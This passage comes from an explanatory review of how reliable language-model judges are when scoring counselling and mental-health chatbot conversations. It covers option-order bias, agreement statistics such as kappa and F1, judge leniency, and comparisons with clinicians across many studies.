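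The positions of the two close options, "feels better" and "solved", may also matter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that bias was generally strongest when a model's top two choices were first and last in the list, and weaker when they were next to each other. The original order puts the two options side by side, so it may be less prone to this bias than orderings 4 and 6, which put them at opposite ends.

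Deng and colleagues used a different order in the prompt for their price-bargaining critic, listing "They have reached a deal" before "They have not reached a deal". The same preference for the last option could therefore make a chatbot look better at counselling and worse at bargaining. The bargaining prompt also includes one worked example of each outcome, which might reduce the effect.

Balancing the order of the options wouldn't remove every bias. The "Solved" option begins with "Yes" wherever it appears, so a critic that tended to say yes, or to avoid saying it, would show the same bias in all eight orderings.

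### Averaging over several orders

Researchers could run the eight orderings on saved transcripts and report how many verdicts change and which positions the critic favours. They could also correct the verdicts by averaging the answers from different orderings, as Xu and colleagues did. However, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) warn in *Fragile preferences* that averaging or randomising the order may not reveal which option a model really favours.

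Researchers had models choose between CVs and between paint colours for a child's room. At temperature 0, a model could choose whichever option came first even though it had an underlying preference. Each option then won half the time across the two orders, which looked like indifference. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and asked repeatedly in both orders, the preferred option won more than half the time.

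The order of the options is a practical problem for counselling critics because the pass threshold is strict. Suppose that, for some conversation, a critic always chooses whichever of "feels better" and "solved" comes first. The original order lists "feels better" before "solved", so the critic always answers "feels better", the average score is 0.5, and the conversation fails. Over the eight orderings, the critic gives each answer four times, so the average is 0.75 and the conversation passes. If the critic always chose the later of the two, the conversation would pass in the original order and over the eight orderings. Balancing the order could therefore raise a chatbot's success rate, even if it made the critic's answers fairer.

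Requiring more than half of the answers to be "solved" would avoid this, because a tie would not pass. If the critic's preference is still unclear, Yin and colleagues' method would be to ask the critic several times in each order at a higher temperature.

Researchers may not need all eight orderings. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, random orderings improved agreement with human ratings about as much as exactly balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Ten readings of the same order at temperature 0 gave only 8% of that improvement.

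Using three random orders of the options would add a modest amount of computation for a counselling critic, because most researchers already collect several answers after each turn and could divide them among the orders. A program that drew all its answers from one prompt would now need three, and the critic would have to process the transcript once for each. With PPDPP's test cases and turn limit, the maximum number of prompts would rise from 1,040 to 3,120.

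## What was found when these critics were checked against human labels and against themselves?

Deng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found close agreement between their critics' verdicts and human labels. But their samples were small, at 50 and 100 conversations, and neither paper reports how many of those conversations people considered unsuccessful. If only a few were, a critic could agree with people most of the time and still be bad at recognising failure.

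### One answer or ten

Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and two small open models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA2-Chat-13B, as critics. They sampled 50 simulated conversations from each of their three tasks (counselling, price bargaining and Italian lessons) and compared the critics' answers with human labels. All three models did well on counselling and bargaining, but the open models could not judge the students' Italian translations.

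In a similar test, they compared ten answers from the critic with one. Ten answers raised the F1 score from 88.2 to 93.4 on counselling, from 91.4 to 93.7 on bargaining and from 90.3 to 94.6 on Italian. F1 applies to one category at a time, such as "solved":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A conversation is a hit if it belongs in the category according to both the critic and the human label, a false alarm if it belongs there according to the critic only, and a miss if it belongs there according to the human label only.

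The paper doesn't specify whether 93.4 is the F1 for successes alone or an average over categories. The difference matters when most conversations succeed, and the success rates in the paper are close to 80%.

| Hypothetical critic | F1 for success | Average of F1 for success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calls everything a success | 88.9 | 44.4 |
| Recognises all 40 successes but only 5 of the 10 failures | 94.1 | 80.4 |

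A score of 93.4 would therefore be unimpressive if it covered only successes, but much better if it were an average. An average seems more likely, because no combination of hits, false alarms and misses in 50 conversations gives exactly 93.4 for a single category. But people may have labelled several turns of each conversation, in which case 93.4 could still be the score for successes alone.

Chance also matters with so few conversations. A critic that gets 47 of 50 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere between 84% and 98%. Asking ten times would add about three correct judgements, though it is encouraging that all three tasks showed a gain.

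F1 also ignores the order of the options. A critic that labels a "feels worse" conversation "solved" is penalized no more than one that labels a "feels better" conversation "solved", although rewarding a chatbot for making someone feel worse is a much more serious error.

Deng and colleagues do not describe the people who labelled the conversations or report how well they agreed. Without a measure of that agreement, it is hard to know how close 93.4 is to the best score a critic could get. The kappa of 0.72 in the same appendix is for the annotators who compared simulated help-seekers with human ones.

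### Three raters with psychology backgrounds

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 100 ESConv dialogues and had three people with backgrounds in psychology judge independently whether the patient's emotional issue had been resolved. The critic judged the same dialogues. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.798 among the three people and 0.786 between their majority vote and the critic.

Comparing the critic's alpha of 0.786 with the human raters' 0.798 makes the critic seem more reliable than it is, because the critic was compared with the raters' majority vote. A majority vote is easier to agree with than a single rater because it cancels out individual mistakes. If the labels are yes or no, half of the issues are resolved, and everyone makes mistakes independently, an alpha of 0.798 among the three people means that each of them is wrong about 5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a fourth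 person with the same skill would reach an alpha of about 0.88 with the majority vote, while the critic's 0.786 implies that it is wrong about 10% of the time, or twice as often as a person.

That would still be a good result. With 100 conversations, though, the critic's alpha could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

It is also unclear whether the raters answered yes or no, or used the critic's seven levels. With seven levels, alpha can count close ratings as partial agreement. This suits an ordinal scale, but two close ratings can still give opposite verdicts if the pass threshold falls between them.

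In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, people assign 20 to each of five levels: "slightly worse", "same", "slightly better", "moderately better" and "significantly better". A critic gives the same ratings, except that it rates the 20 "significantly better" conversations as "moderately better". If the levels are equally spaced, alpha is 0.94. With the option scores that Yang and colleagues use, it is 0.82, which is still higher than the 0.786 they report. But under their strict threshold, the success rate is 20% by the human ratings and 0% by the critic's.

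To rule this out, the researchers would have to report how often the critic's and the raters' scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the critic in testing and Qwen2.5-72B in training, but they don't say which one they checked. They also don't say whether the 100 dialogues were the original human chats or new ones simulated from the ESConv cases. If they were the originals, the check did not cover simulated help-seekers. Few of the dialogues would also have been failures by the help-seekers' own ratings, because ESConv generally includes only chats after which distress had fallen.

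### What the raters and the critic had in common

In both checks, the people presumably read the same transcripts as the critic. If a simulated help-seeker ends with thanks and a promise to try something, a human reader may well conclude that the conversation helped, and so may the critic. Their agreement is evidence that the critic judges transcripts much as people do, but it is weaker evidence about how a real help-seeker would have felt.

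Yang and colleagues also report that the human raters and the critic used "consistent evaluation criteria", which probably means the same definitions. Comparing their ratings is a sensible way to check whether the critic applies the definitions as people would, but it can't reveal problems with the definitions. For example, a rater who has to choose between "feels better" and "solved" can't record that someone has made progress on a problem and is more frightened as a result.

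Raters could answer two separate questions, one about the person's feelings and one about the problem, before they see the critic's options. Researchers could then check which set of answers the critic's verdicts match more closely.

Later researchers changed the wording, so the earlier checks don't necessarily apply to their critics. For example, if someone has a good plan but is no calmer, a human label of "feels the same" would be wrong under the rules that Zhu and colleagues added.

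Some later papers include a different kind of human evaluation. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, three annotators compared pairs of dialogues without knowing which method had produced each one, and chose the one that supported the user better. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.475 to 0.612, depending on the methods and dataset. Such preferences can show whether people like the chatbot that the critic rates higher, but not whether the critic is correct when it labels a particular help-seeker's problem as solved. An annotator may prefer one dialogue even if neither helped the user.

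### When 87% agreement means little

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can tell us almost nothing about how a critic judges conversations that failed to solve the person's problem.

| | Human: solved | Human: unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Critic: solved | 25 | 2 |
| Critic: unsolved | 2 | 1 |

The critic and the human rater agree on 26 of the 30 conversations, or 87%. But each calls 90% of the conversations solved, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, as in the earlier example with a clinician. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.26. The critic also rated as unsolved only one of the three conversations that the human rater did.

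*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real result that is very similar. The study tested how well emotional-support chatbots remember a user over many sessions. GPT-4o rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 on memory, personalisation and emotional support, and its ratings were compared with human ratings on a sample of 30 dialogues. The comparison covered two versions of a chatbot, one that received the user's full history and one that retrieved only the most relevant sessions.

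| Version | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Retrieved sessions | 86.7% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o agreed with people more often on the second version, yet its kappa was much lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to a ceiling effect, because nearly all the human ratings were at the top of the scale. GPT-4o's ratings were also near the top, averaging 4.90 on all three criteria in the main experiment. They argue that exact agreement and the average difference are better measures in this case.

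The small disagreements support their point, but a judge that gave every dialogue a 5 would also have had high agreement and a small average difference. The sample had too few poor dialogues to show whether GPT-4o could recognise one.

Human raters can also agree on most scores and still have a low kappa. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored the quality of medical conversations. On one criterion, 97.05% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01, slightly worse than chance. On another, 86.6% were identical and kappa was 0.29. More than 90% of the conversations had received the top score on both criteria. In *FACES* (2026), which compares emotional-support systems, a judge's exact agreement with people was higher on one dataset than on another, but its kappa was lower because the judge's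 labels and the human labels were both more concentrated on one system.

Kappa also has a weakness when failures are rare, because it then depends on very few conversations. In the example above, if the critic had caught one of the two unsolved conversations it missed, agreement would have risen only from 87% to 90%, but kappa would have doubled to 0.52. A kappa of 0.19 from 30 dialogues is therefore a reason to collect more poor dialogues before concluding that the judge is bad.

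Kappa can also be misleadingly high if researchers pool easy and hard cases. Suppose the critic and the human rater also judge the same 30 conversations after the first turn, and both call all 30 unsolved. Over all 60 judgements, agreement is 93% and kappa is 0.87, but kappa for the finished conversations is still 0.26.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots support people in crisis, shows how large this effect can be. Three human raters decided whether replies met various criteria, some of which applied to only 5% of replies and others to 90%. Their kappa was 0.640 across all 2,908 judgements, but averaged 0.434 when calculated separately for each type of criterion. The paper attributes most of that drop to the uneven base rates rather than to confusion among the raters.

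The most informative report on a counselling critic would be a full table comparing human labels with critic labels for finished conversations, with enough failures to count. If failures are rare, researchers could include more of them in the sample, as long as they don't treat the resulting agreement as typical of ordinary conversations.

### Asking the same critic again

A critic can't be accurate if its answers about the same transcript keep changing. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report how often their critic's ten answers differed, although both collected the data to calculate it. The improvement from 88.2 to 93.4 is indirect evidence that ChatGPT's answers varied in 2023, because asking more than once would have made no difference if all ten had always been the same.

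Newer models seem to be more consistent, at least on simple tasks. In the film-review experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely or never changed a rating when they received the same prompt twice. A critic may be less consistent when it rates a counselling conversation, which is longer and often has a less clear outcome.

The verdict can change between runs even when the average score barely moves. Take the earlier example of a critic that answers "solved" 5% of the time and "feels better" otherwise, with ten answers per check and a strict threshold of 0.5. Across two checks of the same transcript, the averages would differ by at most 0.05 in 89% of cases, but the verdicts would match only 52% of the time. Researchers who test repeatability should therefore repeat the whole check and compare the verdicts as well as the scores.

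More answers reduce this kind of randomness, but they can't correct a critic that tends to be wrong in the same direction. For an averaged score:

average squared error = bias² + variance / number of answers

Bias is the difference between the critic's long-run average score and the correct score, and variance is how much its individual scores scatter around that average. Averaging more answers reduces the error from variance but not the bias.

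Suppose the correct answer for a conversation is "feels better" (0.5), but the critic answers "solved" 30% of the time. Its long-run average is 0.65, so the bias is 0.15. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.27 with one answer, 0.17 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred, and it never falls below the bias. Under the strict threshold, averaging ten answers instead of using one would raise the chance of wrongly passing the conversation from 30% to 97%.

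The 2023 results suggest that the critic's mistakes were not purely random. If we treat the F1 scores as rough accuracies, a single answer was wrong about 12% of the time, and the majority of ten answers was wrong about 7% of the time. If mistakes were random and equally likely for every conversation, the majority would have been wrong less than 1% of the time. For some conversations, the chance that an answer differed from the human label must therefore have been close to half or higher. Some of those labels may also have been doubtful, which extra answers would not fix.

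### Asking a different model

Agreement between different models is a harder test than agreement between repeated runs of one model, because different models don't share all the same tendencies. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air as judges to compare replies to Reddit posts by people in distress. The judges chose which of two replies suited the poster better, not whether a problem had been solved. The table's last column leaves out comparisons that either judge called a tie.

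| Judges | Exact agreement | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Han and colleagues point out that these figures are similar to or higher than the agreement between people in the 2023 study of chatbot preferences by Zheng and colleagues (0.63 with ties and 0.81 without). But that study used general questions, and percent agreement again needs a correction for chance. GPT-4o mini preferred the paper's own method in about 79% of comparisons and DeepSeek in about 77%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 65% of the time, so an agreement of 0.82 would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.5.

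The judges answered "tie" in at most 0.4% of single comparisons, yet leaving ties out raised agreement between two judges by 15 or 16 percentage points. For that to happen, at least one of the two must have had a tie on roughly a sixth or more of the reply pairs. Each judge compared every pair of replies six times, three times in each order, so its six answers probably often split evenly. Han and colleagues don't explain how they combined the six answers. If even splits did produce the ties, the judges gave inconsistent answers fairly often, perhaps because some of them tended to pick whichever reply came first or last.

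A good result for one judge model doesn't guarantee a good result for another on the same task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The judges checked each reply against seven criteria, such as whether it validated a delusion. Averaged over 25 runs, agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

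The human labels from 2023 support using that year's ChatGPT, with that year's prompt, as a counselling critic, but that support doesn't automatically extend to GPT-4o or GPT-5. A newer model may well be better, but it could also be stricter about what counts as "solved", which would change the measured success rates even if the model agreed with people more often.

Researchers could combine several models, which helps if the models make different mistakes. If three equally good models made independent errors, the variance of their average error would be a third of a single model's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would be 73% of a single model's, because the models would often be wrong about the same conversations.

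The *MindTailor* results give some reason to expect such shared errors. The judges' exact agreement was 0.66 to 0.76 with each other, but only 0.49 to 0.69 with experts trained in psychology. Part of the gap may come from inconsistency among the experts, or from the way Han and colleagues converted their ratings and rankings into preferences. But three models that all preferred warm, fluent replies would also agree with each other more than with the experts, and a vote among them would keep that preference.

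## How well do language-model judges agree with clinicians?

In several recent studies, language-model judges agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Agreement was highest when the task was to find something specific in the text, such as whether a doctor had given in to a patient's demand. It was lower for broad qualities such as empathy, which the models also tended to rate more favourably than clinicians did.

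Most of these studies tested safety, therapeutic skill or the quality of single replies. The clinicians didn't assess whether a conversation had solved the help-seeker's problem, so high agreement in one of these studies doesn't mean that a counselling critic is equally accurate. The studies still suggest which kinds of question language-model judges answer well and in which direction they tend to err.

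### Responses to suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed comparisons of language-model judges with clinicians. It examines VERA-MH, an automated safety test from the company Spring Health. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test replies, and a judge reads the finished conversation. The judge rates five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it noticed a possible risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. The possible ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

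Six licensed clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Krippendorff's alpha among the clinicians was 0.77. Agreement with their consensus was 0.81 for GPT-4o and between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other judge models. The four judges had an alpha of 0.78 with each other. When one model rated all the conversations five times, the alpha between its runs was between 0.92 and 0.98, so the differences between judges were stable.

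A consensus is easier to agree with than a single clinician, so comparing individual ratings is fairer. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians about as often (232 of 1,350 comparisons) as the clinicians disagreed with each other (229 of 1,350).

In the most common type of disagreement (19.8% of the total), GPT-4o rated behaviour as having high potential for harm and a clinician rated it as best practice. Bentley and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is cautious. But GPT-4o underrated behaviour that a clinician rated as having high potential for harm (61 comparisons) slightly more often than it gave that rating when the clinician didn't (53). Depending on the model, the judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings of high potential for harm in the clinicians' consensus.

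The scoring rules help explain why disagreements were often extreme. One serious failure, such as not giving a crisis line to a user who needs one, changes a rating from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", so two raters who disagree only about whether that failure occurred give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. The clinicians' most common disagreement with each other was also between these two ratings.

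The judge in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) had far more guidance than a counselling critic usually gets. It answered up to 35 questions one at a time, most of them yes-or-no, and a program then worked out the ratings from the answers. The designers found that this format made clinicians more consistent with each other and with the judge. A counselling critic that chooses between four undefined sentences may not come close to an agreement of 0.81.

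The clinicians' agreement may also be higher than usual. They all worked for Spring Health, trained together on the rating form, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians with different training might interpret the same rules differently.

Agreement also varied with the chatbot under test. When GPT-4o was the judge, its alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for conversations with Gemini 3, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. GPT-4o may have favoured its own replies, but the clinicians were also most consistent on the GPT-4o conversations, so these may have been easier to rate. In practice sessions, the raters had been less consistent about chatbots that wrote longer replies covering several things.

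Early versions of the simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely at the end of a conversation. Belli and colleagues then told them to leave when they no longer expected useful information, and many conversations ended in apparent frustration. A similar instruction would be easy to add to the help-seeker's prompt in a counselling test.

### Therapeutic skill

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to rate how well a therapist delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The scale covers 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, collaborating with the client and assigning homework, each rated from 0 to 6. Two licensed practitioners with CBT training rated 116 simulated sessions of ten messages each.

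The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners. Huang and colleagues compare this with a reliability of 0.59 among human raters in a 1986 study that used the scale on real therapy sessions. The two figures may not be the same kind of statistic, so the comparison is rough.

The two practitioners both rated a fifth of the sessions, about 23, and their average rank correlation with each other was 0.58 across all 11 skills. The researchers left two skills out of the judge's average because the practitioners agreed poorly on them. On the remaining nine, the practitioners averaged 0.61 and the judge 0.56, but with so few shared sessions the gap could be due to chance.

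Adding short examples of each skill to the judge's instructions raised Claude's correlation from 0.51 to 0.56 and DeepSeek R1's from 0.48 to 0.52, but didn't help OpenAI's o3-mini. Giving judges whole example sessions with human ratings made the results substantially worse, possibly because the prompt became too long. Scored examples had helped GPT-5 in the clock-drawing experiment, but transcripts are much longer than single drawings, so short excerpts might work better for a counselling critic than complete labelled conversations.

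The judge also distinguished good therapy from bad when the difference was large. The researchers ran it on 133 sessions led by human clinicians that others had already labelled high or low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality sessions 0.13. The difference between a person feeling better and having their problem solved is likely to be much harder to detect.

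### Ranking chatbots and scoring replies

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) calculated three measures in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, because a judge can rank chatbots correctly while overrating them all. Consistency is an intraclass correlation that is unaffected by a constant difference between the judge's scores and the experts'. Agreement is a stricter version that is lowered by such a difference. Leniency is the judge's average score minus the experts' average.

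Three experts with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 messages about mental health. Each message had ten replies, one from a person and nine from language models. Four judge models rated the same replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The table shows the lowest and highest result among the four judge models.

| Attribute | Consistency | Agreement | Leniency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
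| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

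Helpfulness is the attribute closest to "feels better", because Badawi and colleagues define it as the capacity to reduce distress and improve the person's emotional state. The judges ranked the sources of replies fairly well on helpfulness, but scored them about half a point or more too high.

The correlations in the table come from average scores for nine sources of replies, so they don't show how accurately a judge rates one reply. The average squared errors are a better measure of that, because they appear to cover individual replies. For helpfulness they were between 0.91 and 1.35. Subtracting each judge's average leniency from its scores would still leave a typical error of 0.8 to 0.9 points on a scale that spans only four. Averaging over 1,000 messages removes much of that error, which is why a judge can rank chatbots well even when its individual scores are unreliable. A counselling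 critic has to decide when each conversation should end, so it doesn't benefit from averaging in the same way.

The judges did worst on safety. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges may lack specialised knowledge. Another explanation is that the nine language models differed too little in safety to be ranked easily. The experts' average scores for the models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96 on safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 on guidance. In the VERA-MH study, by contrast, 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm", and the judges agreed well with the clinicians.

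Low variety can also be a problem when most of the dialogues are harmful. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts decided whether the counsellor in each of 100 dialogues had behaved harmfully. A judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge flagged more than nine in ten of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, so it must have been much worse at recognising harmless ones. The sample came from categories of unsafe behaviour, so harmless dialogues were probably rare.

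### Specific events and broad qualities

Judges seem to agree with clinicians most about events that are visible in a transcript. In the simulated emergency consultations described earlier, Peng and colleagues compared a panel of three judges with two physicians. They found kappas of 0.94 and 0.96 on whether the doctor had given in to the patient, which a reader can check by looking for a promised scan or prescription. The kappas were lower, at 0.77 and 0.87, on whether the doctor had refused appropriately, which takes more judgement.

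Agreement figures are usually lower for broad qualities. In *Beyond Empathy* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash and experts with clinical training rated 500 counselling cases. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.59 for empathy and insight, 0.57 for attunement, 0.54 for support and autonomy, and 0.44 for safety and boundaries. This is only rough support for the pattern, because rank correlations and kappas aren't directly comparable and the cases were different.

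*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* similarly attributes the very low agreement between model judges and people in an earlier mental-health study to its use of a ten-point scale and broad criteria that weren't specific to any condition.

"Has the Patient's issue been solved?" is a broad question. A language-model judge and a clinician might agree more easily on narrower questions, such as whether the help-seeker named a next step, reported having taken it, or was still describing the same fear. A program could then derive the verdict from the answers, as VERA-MH does for suicide risk. But narrower questions help only if they cover what matters, and someone would still have to decide which combinations of answers count as "solved".

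### Are judges lenient or harsh?

Language-model judges tend to be lenient about warmth and general quality. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) adds to the evidence from the empathy and helpfulness results. Its panel of judge models gave simulated therapy sessions scores close to the maximum, while clinical experts were more reserved.

An average score can hide this tendency. In a separate part of *TherapyGym*, the judge and the two practitioners rated 20 sessions with an untrained chatbot. Their average scores were almost identical, at 0.16 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the judge gave higher scores than the practitioners for understanding (0.43 versus 0.26) and interpersonal effectiveness (0.58 versus 0.38). It gave lower scores for most of the other skills, including asking for feedback, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

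In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health chatbots for patients, a panel of judge models gave lower scores than licensed clinicians did, by an average of 0.95 points on clinical safety and 0.52 points on the choice of how urgently a patient needed care. The panel gave higher scores than the clinicians only on whether the chatbot had completed the task, by 0.22 points. The panel's scores were within one point of the clinicians' in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the attribute, but this measure can miss a consistent bias, because a judge that always scored one point too low would reach 100%.

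These opposite tendencies may come partly from the judges' instructions. A safety rubric lists things that can go wrong, and a judge that looks for them will often find one. A question about empathy directs the judge to what the chatbot did well, and most chatbots write warmly.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, show that instructions can greatly affect a model's judgments. They asked judge models whether answers to patients' medical questions left out anything important. Llama 3.3 70B found 27% of the incomplete answers in one dataset when given a five-point scale and no examples, but 68% when given examples and told to search for omissions.

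Llama's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.75, but the model had only become more likely to call answers incomplete. It was no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Its AUC, the chance that a complete answer scores higher than an incomplete one, went from 0.65 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guesswork. A higher F1 score therefore doesn't always mean better judgement.

Judges were lenient on task completion and helpfulness, the attributes most like "solved" and "feels better". This is a reason to expect counselling critics to be lenient too, though not every critic will be. The GPT-5 critic in Zhu and colleagues' tests, for example, passed none of the untrained chatbots' conversations.

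### Is it easier to compare two conversations?

A judge that adds half a point to every score will still choose the better of two conversations. *ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) compared conversations for a similar reason. Two chatbots talked separately to the same simulated help-seeker, and the model o1-mini decided which had done better on each of nine counselling skills. It compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its answer changed.

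The skills belong to three stages of counselling: exploring the person's feelings, helping them gain insight, and planning action. Two PhD-level annotators, who may not have been clinicians, compared 100 of the same pairs. When the researchers combined the skills within each stage and left out ties, o1-mini chose the same winner as the annotators 86% of the time for exploration, 83% for insight and 85% for action.

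Each of these figures comes from only 27 to 29 comparisons, so the true rates could plausibly lie between about 65% and 94%. Before the researchers combined the skills, they had 230 to 322 comparisons per stage, and the match rates were 88%, 73% and 74%. For individual skills, the rates ranged from 91% for empathic understanding to 58% for judging whether the person was ready for insight. With ties left out, guessing would be right half the time.

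Many of the comparisons may also have been easy. The researchers tested three language models, each with and without guidelines from a counselling textbook, which made six chatbots. The judge's criteria came from the same textbook. Nine of the 15 possible pairings compared a chatbot that had the guidelines with one that didn't.

The 91% for empathic understanding is encouraging because judges in the study by Badawi and colleagues overrated empathy more than anything else. Comparing conversations may cancel out much of that leniency. However, the two studies used different judges, conversations and raters. Testing whether comparisons are easier would require the same clinicians and the same judge to both rate and compare the same transcripts.

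Pairwise comparisons don't always produce high agreement. In Han and colleagues' study of replies to Reddit posts, language-model judges and experts favoured the same reply in 58% to 77% of cases without ties, though the experts had not compared the replies in pairs.

Comparisons can also exaggerate how much better one chatbot is than another. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot trained on the preferences of simulated patients with the original model. Six licensed clinicians each read 100 posts with a reply from each model. GPT-5, the judge, voted as 50 simulated patients with profiles taken from a survey of people with mental-health problems.

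On overall preference, GPT-5 chose the trained model for every post on which the clinicians had a majority preference. The clinicians' majority chose the trained model for 64 posts and the original model for about 27, and the rest were tied. GPT-5 correctly identified the model the clinicians preferred overall but exaggerated its lead. Its agreement with the clinicians was 70.3%, the same as a program that always chose the trained model would get, and kappa was zero.

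Comparing two conversations doesn't remove a judge's preference for one chatbot's style, such as warm wording. It also can't show whether either conversation solved the person's problem, because the better one may still have failed.

### What it means to match a clinician

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other, which is sometimes called the human ceiling. Beikzadeh and colleagues calculated this ceiling by comparing each clinician with the majority of the others. This is fairer than comparing two individual clinicians, because the judge was also compared with a majority.

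In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four experts sorted 206 messages into six kinds of mental-health crisis or "no crisis". Three language models did the same, and gpt-4o-mini agreed most with the experts. The table shows this result alongside others for which both kinds of agreement are available.

| Study | Question | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
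|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Did the doctor refuse appropriately? | kappa 0.895 | kappa 0.771 and 0.874 |
| Chi and colleagues | How soothing is the reply? | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Chi and colleagues | How far does the reply endorse the writer's view? | kappa 0.40 | kappa 0.63 and 0.65 |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | What kind of crisis is it? | kappa 0.553 | kappa 0.645 |
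| Beikzadeh and colleagues | Which reply is safer? | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues | Which reply is better overall? | 65.5% | 70.3% |

The judges came out ahead on the three of six questions where the clinicians agreed least. On overall preference, the kappa among all six clinicians was only 0.048, barely better than chance. Matching clinicians on such a question is very weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

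Chi and colleagues warn that their judges did not outperform the experts, because they compared the judges with the average of two experts. If two experts correlate at r, a third who is just as good should correlate with their average at:

r × √(2 / (1 + r))

For soothing, the formula gives 0.84 for a third expert, and the judges did clearly worse. For endorsing the writer's view, it gives 0.48, and the judges did better. But the experts' agreement on that question was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. At 0.64, the formula gives 0.71, which is higher than the judges achieved. The formula's results are approximate because it treats kappa as a correlation.

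Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared gpt-4o-mini with each expert separately, so averaging can't explain the result for crisis messages. The experts came from different backgrounds, including psychology and personal experience of mental-health problems, so each may have read the categories a little differently. The model may have followed the written definitions more closely. Its labels would then represent the group's judgments well, though they could still contain the same mistakes.

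A judge that agrees with clinicians as often as they agree with each other may still make worse mistakes. Suppose two clinicians read 100 conversations, of which 80 are clear successes, 10 are clear failures and 10 are borderline. They agree on all the clear cases and disagree on every borderline one, so their agreement is 90%. A judge recognises all the clear successes, sides with each clinician on half of the borderline cases, and mistakes half of the clear failures for successes. Its agreement with each clinician is also 90%.

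Researchers could detect mistakes about clear cases by checking the judge separately on conversations where the clinicians were unanimous. Beikzadeh and colleagues did this and found that GPT-5 generally agreed with the majority more often when the majority was larger. This is reassuring because mistakes about clear cases are harder to excuse than mistakes about cases that divided the clinicians.

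Clinicians can all agree and still be wrong, especially if they see only a transcript. The studies of therapists' notes and predictions showed that clinicians often miss that a client is getting worse, even when they meet the client in person.

### The same verdict for different reasons

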